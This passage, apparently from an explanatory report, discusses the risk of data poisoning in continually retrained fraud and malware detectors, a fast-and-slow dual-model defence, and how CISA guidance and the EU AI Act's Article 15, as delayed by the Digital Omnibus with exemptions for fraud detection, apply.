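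The available measurements mostly compare updating with not updating. In the studies described earlier, updated detectors caught about two percentage points more of the malware in Saul and colleagues' tests and four points more of the fraud at Coinbase. Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that drift-triggered retraining lost little accuracy, which suggests that operators can skip some updates. None of these comparisons included poisoning.

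An operator can avoid part of the trade-off by running a model that updates quickly alongside one that updates slowly. The fast model learns about new frauds, while the slow one may still flag activity that the fast one accepts because of poisoning. Sending analysts every case on which the models disagree would create extra false alarms, so the operator would have to choose the riskiest ones. A patient attacker could eventually poison the slow model too, but that would take longer and give staff more chances to notice.

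### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The US and allied guidance is voluntary. CISA announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* and encouraged defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its relevant requirements cover only systems that the law classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs when these systems continue to learn after release. A missed fraud that becomes a "genuine" training example is a clear case of such a feedback loop. According to a summary by Securiti, a data security company, the article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

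These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in employment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products subject to EU safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

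Most bank fraud detectors will be exempt even then. Glacis' *Annex III Classification* quotes the entry on systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which makes an exception for "detecting financial fraud". The amendments left this exception in place. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* by the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't class a system as high-risk if its main purpose is fraud detection. The guidelines treat anti-money-laundering systems similarly unless they also assess creditworthiness.

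The draft guidelines contain no such exception for systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance, even if those systems also help detect fraud. A separate fraud detector with its own purpose could still fall outside the high-risk category.

For detectors that do count as high-risk, the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains two further exceptions. The high-risk rules will generally apply to systems in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Products that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, will automatically count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in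 Article 15, so even operators who must comply may be unsure what it requires.
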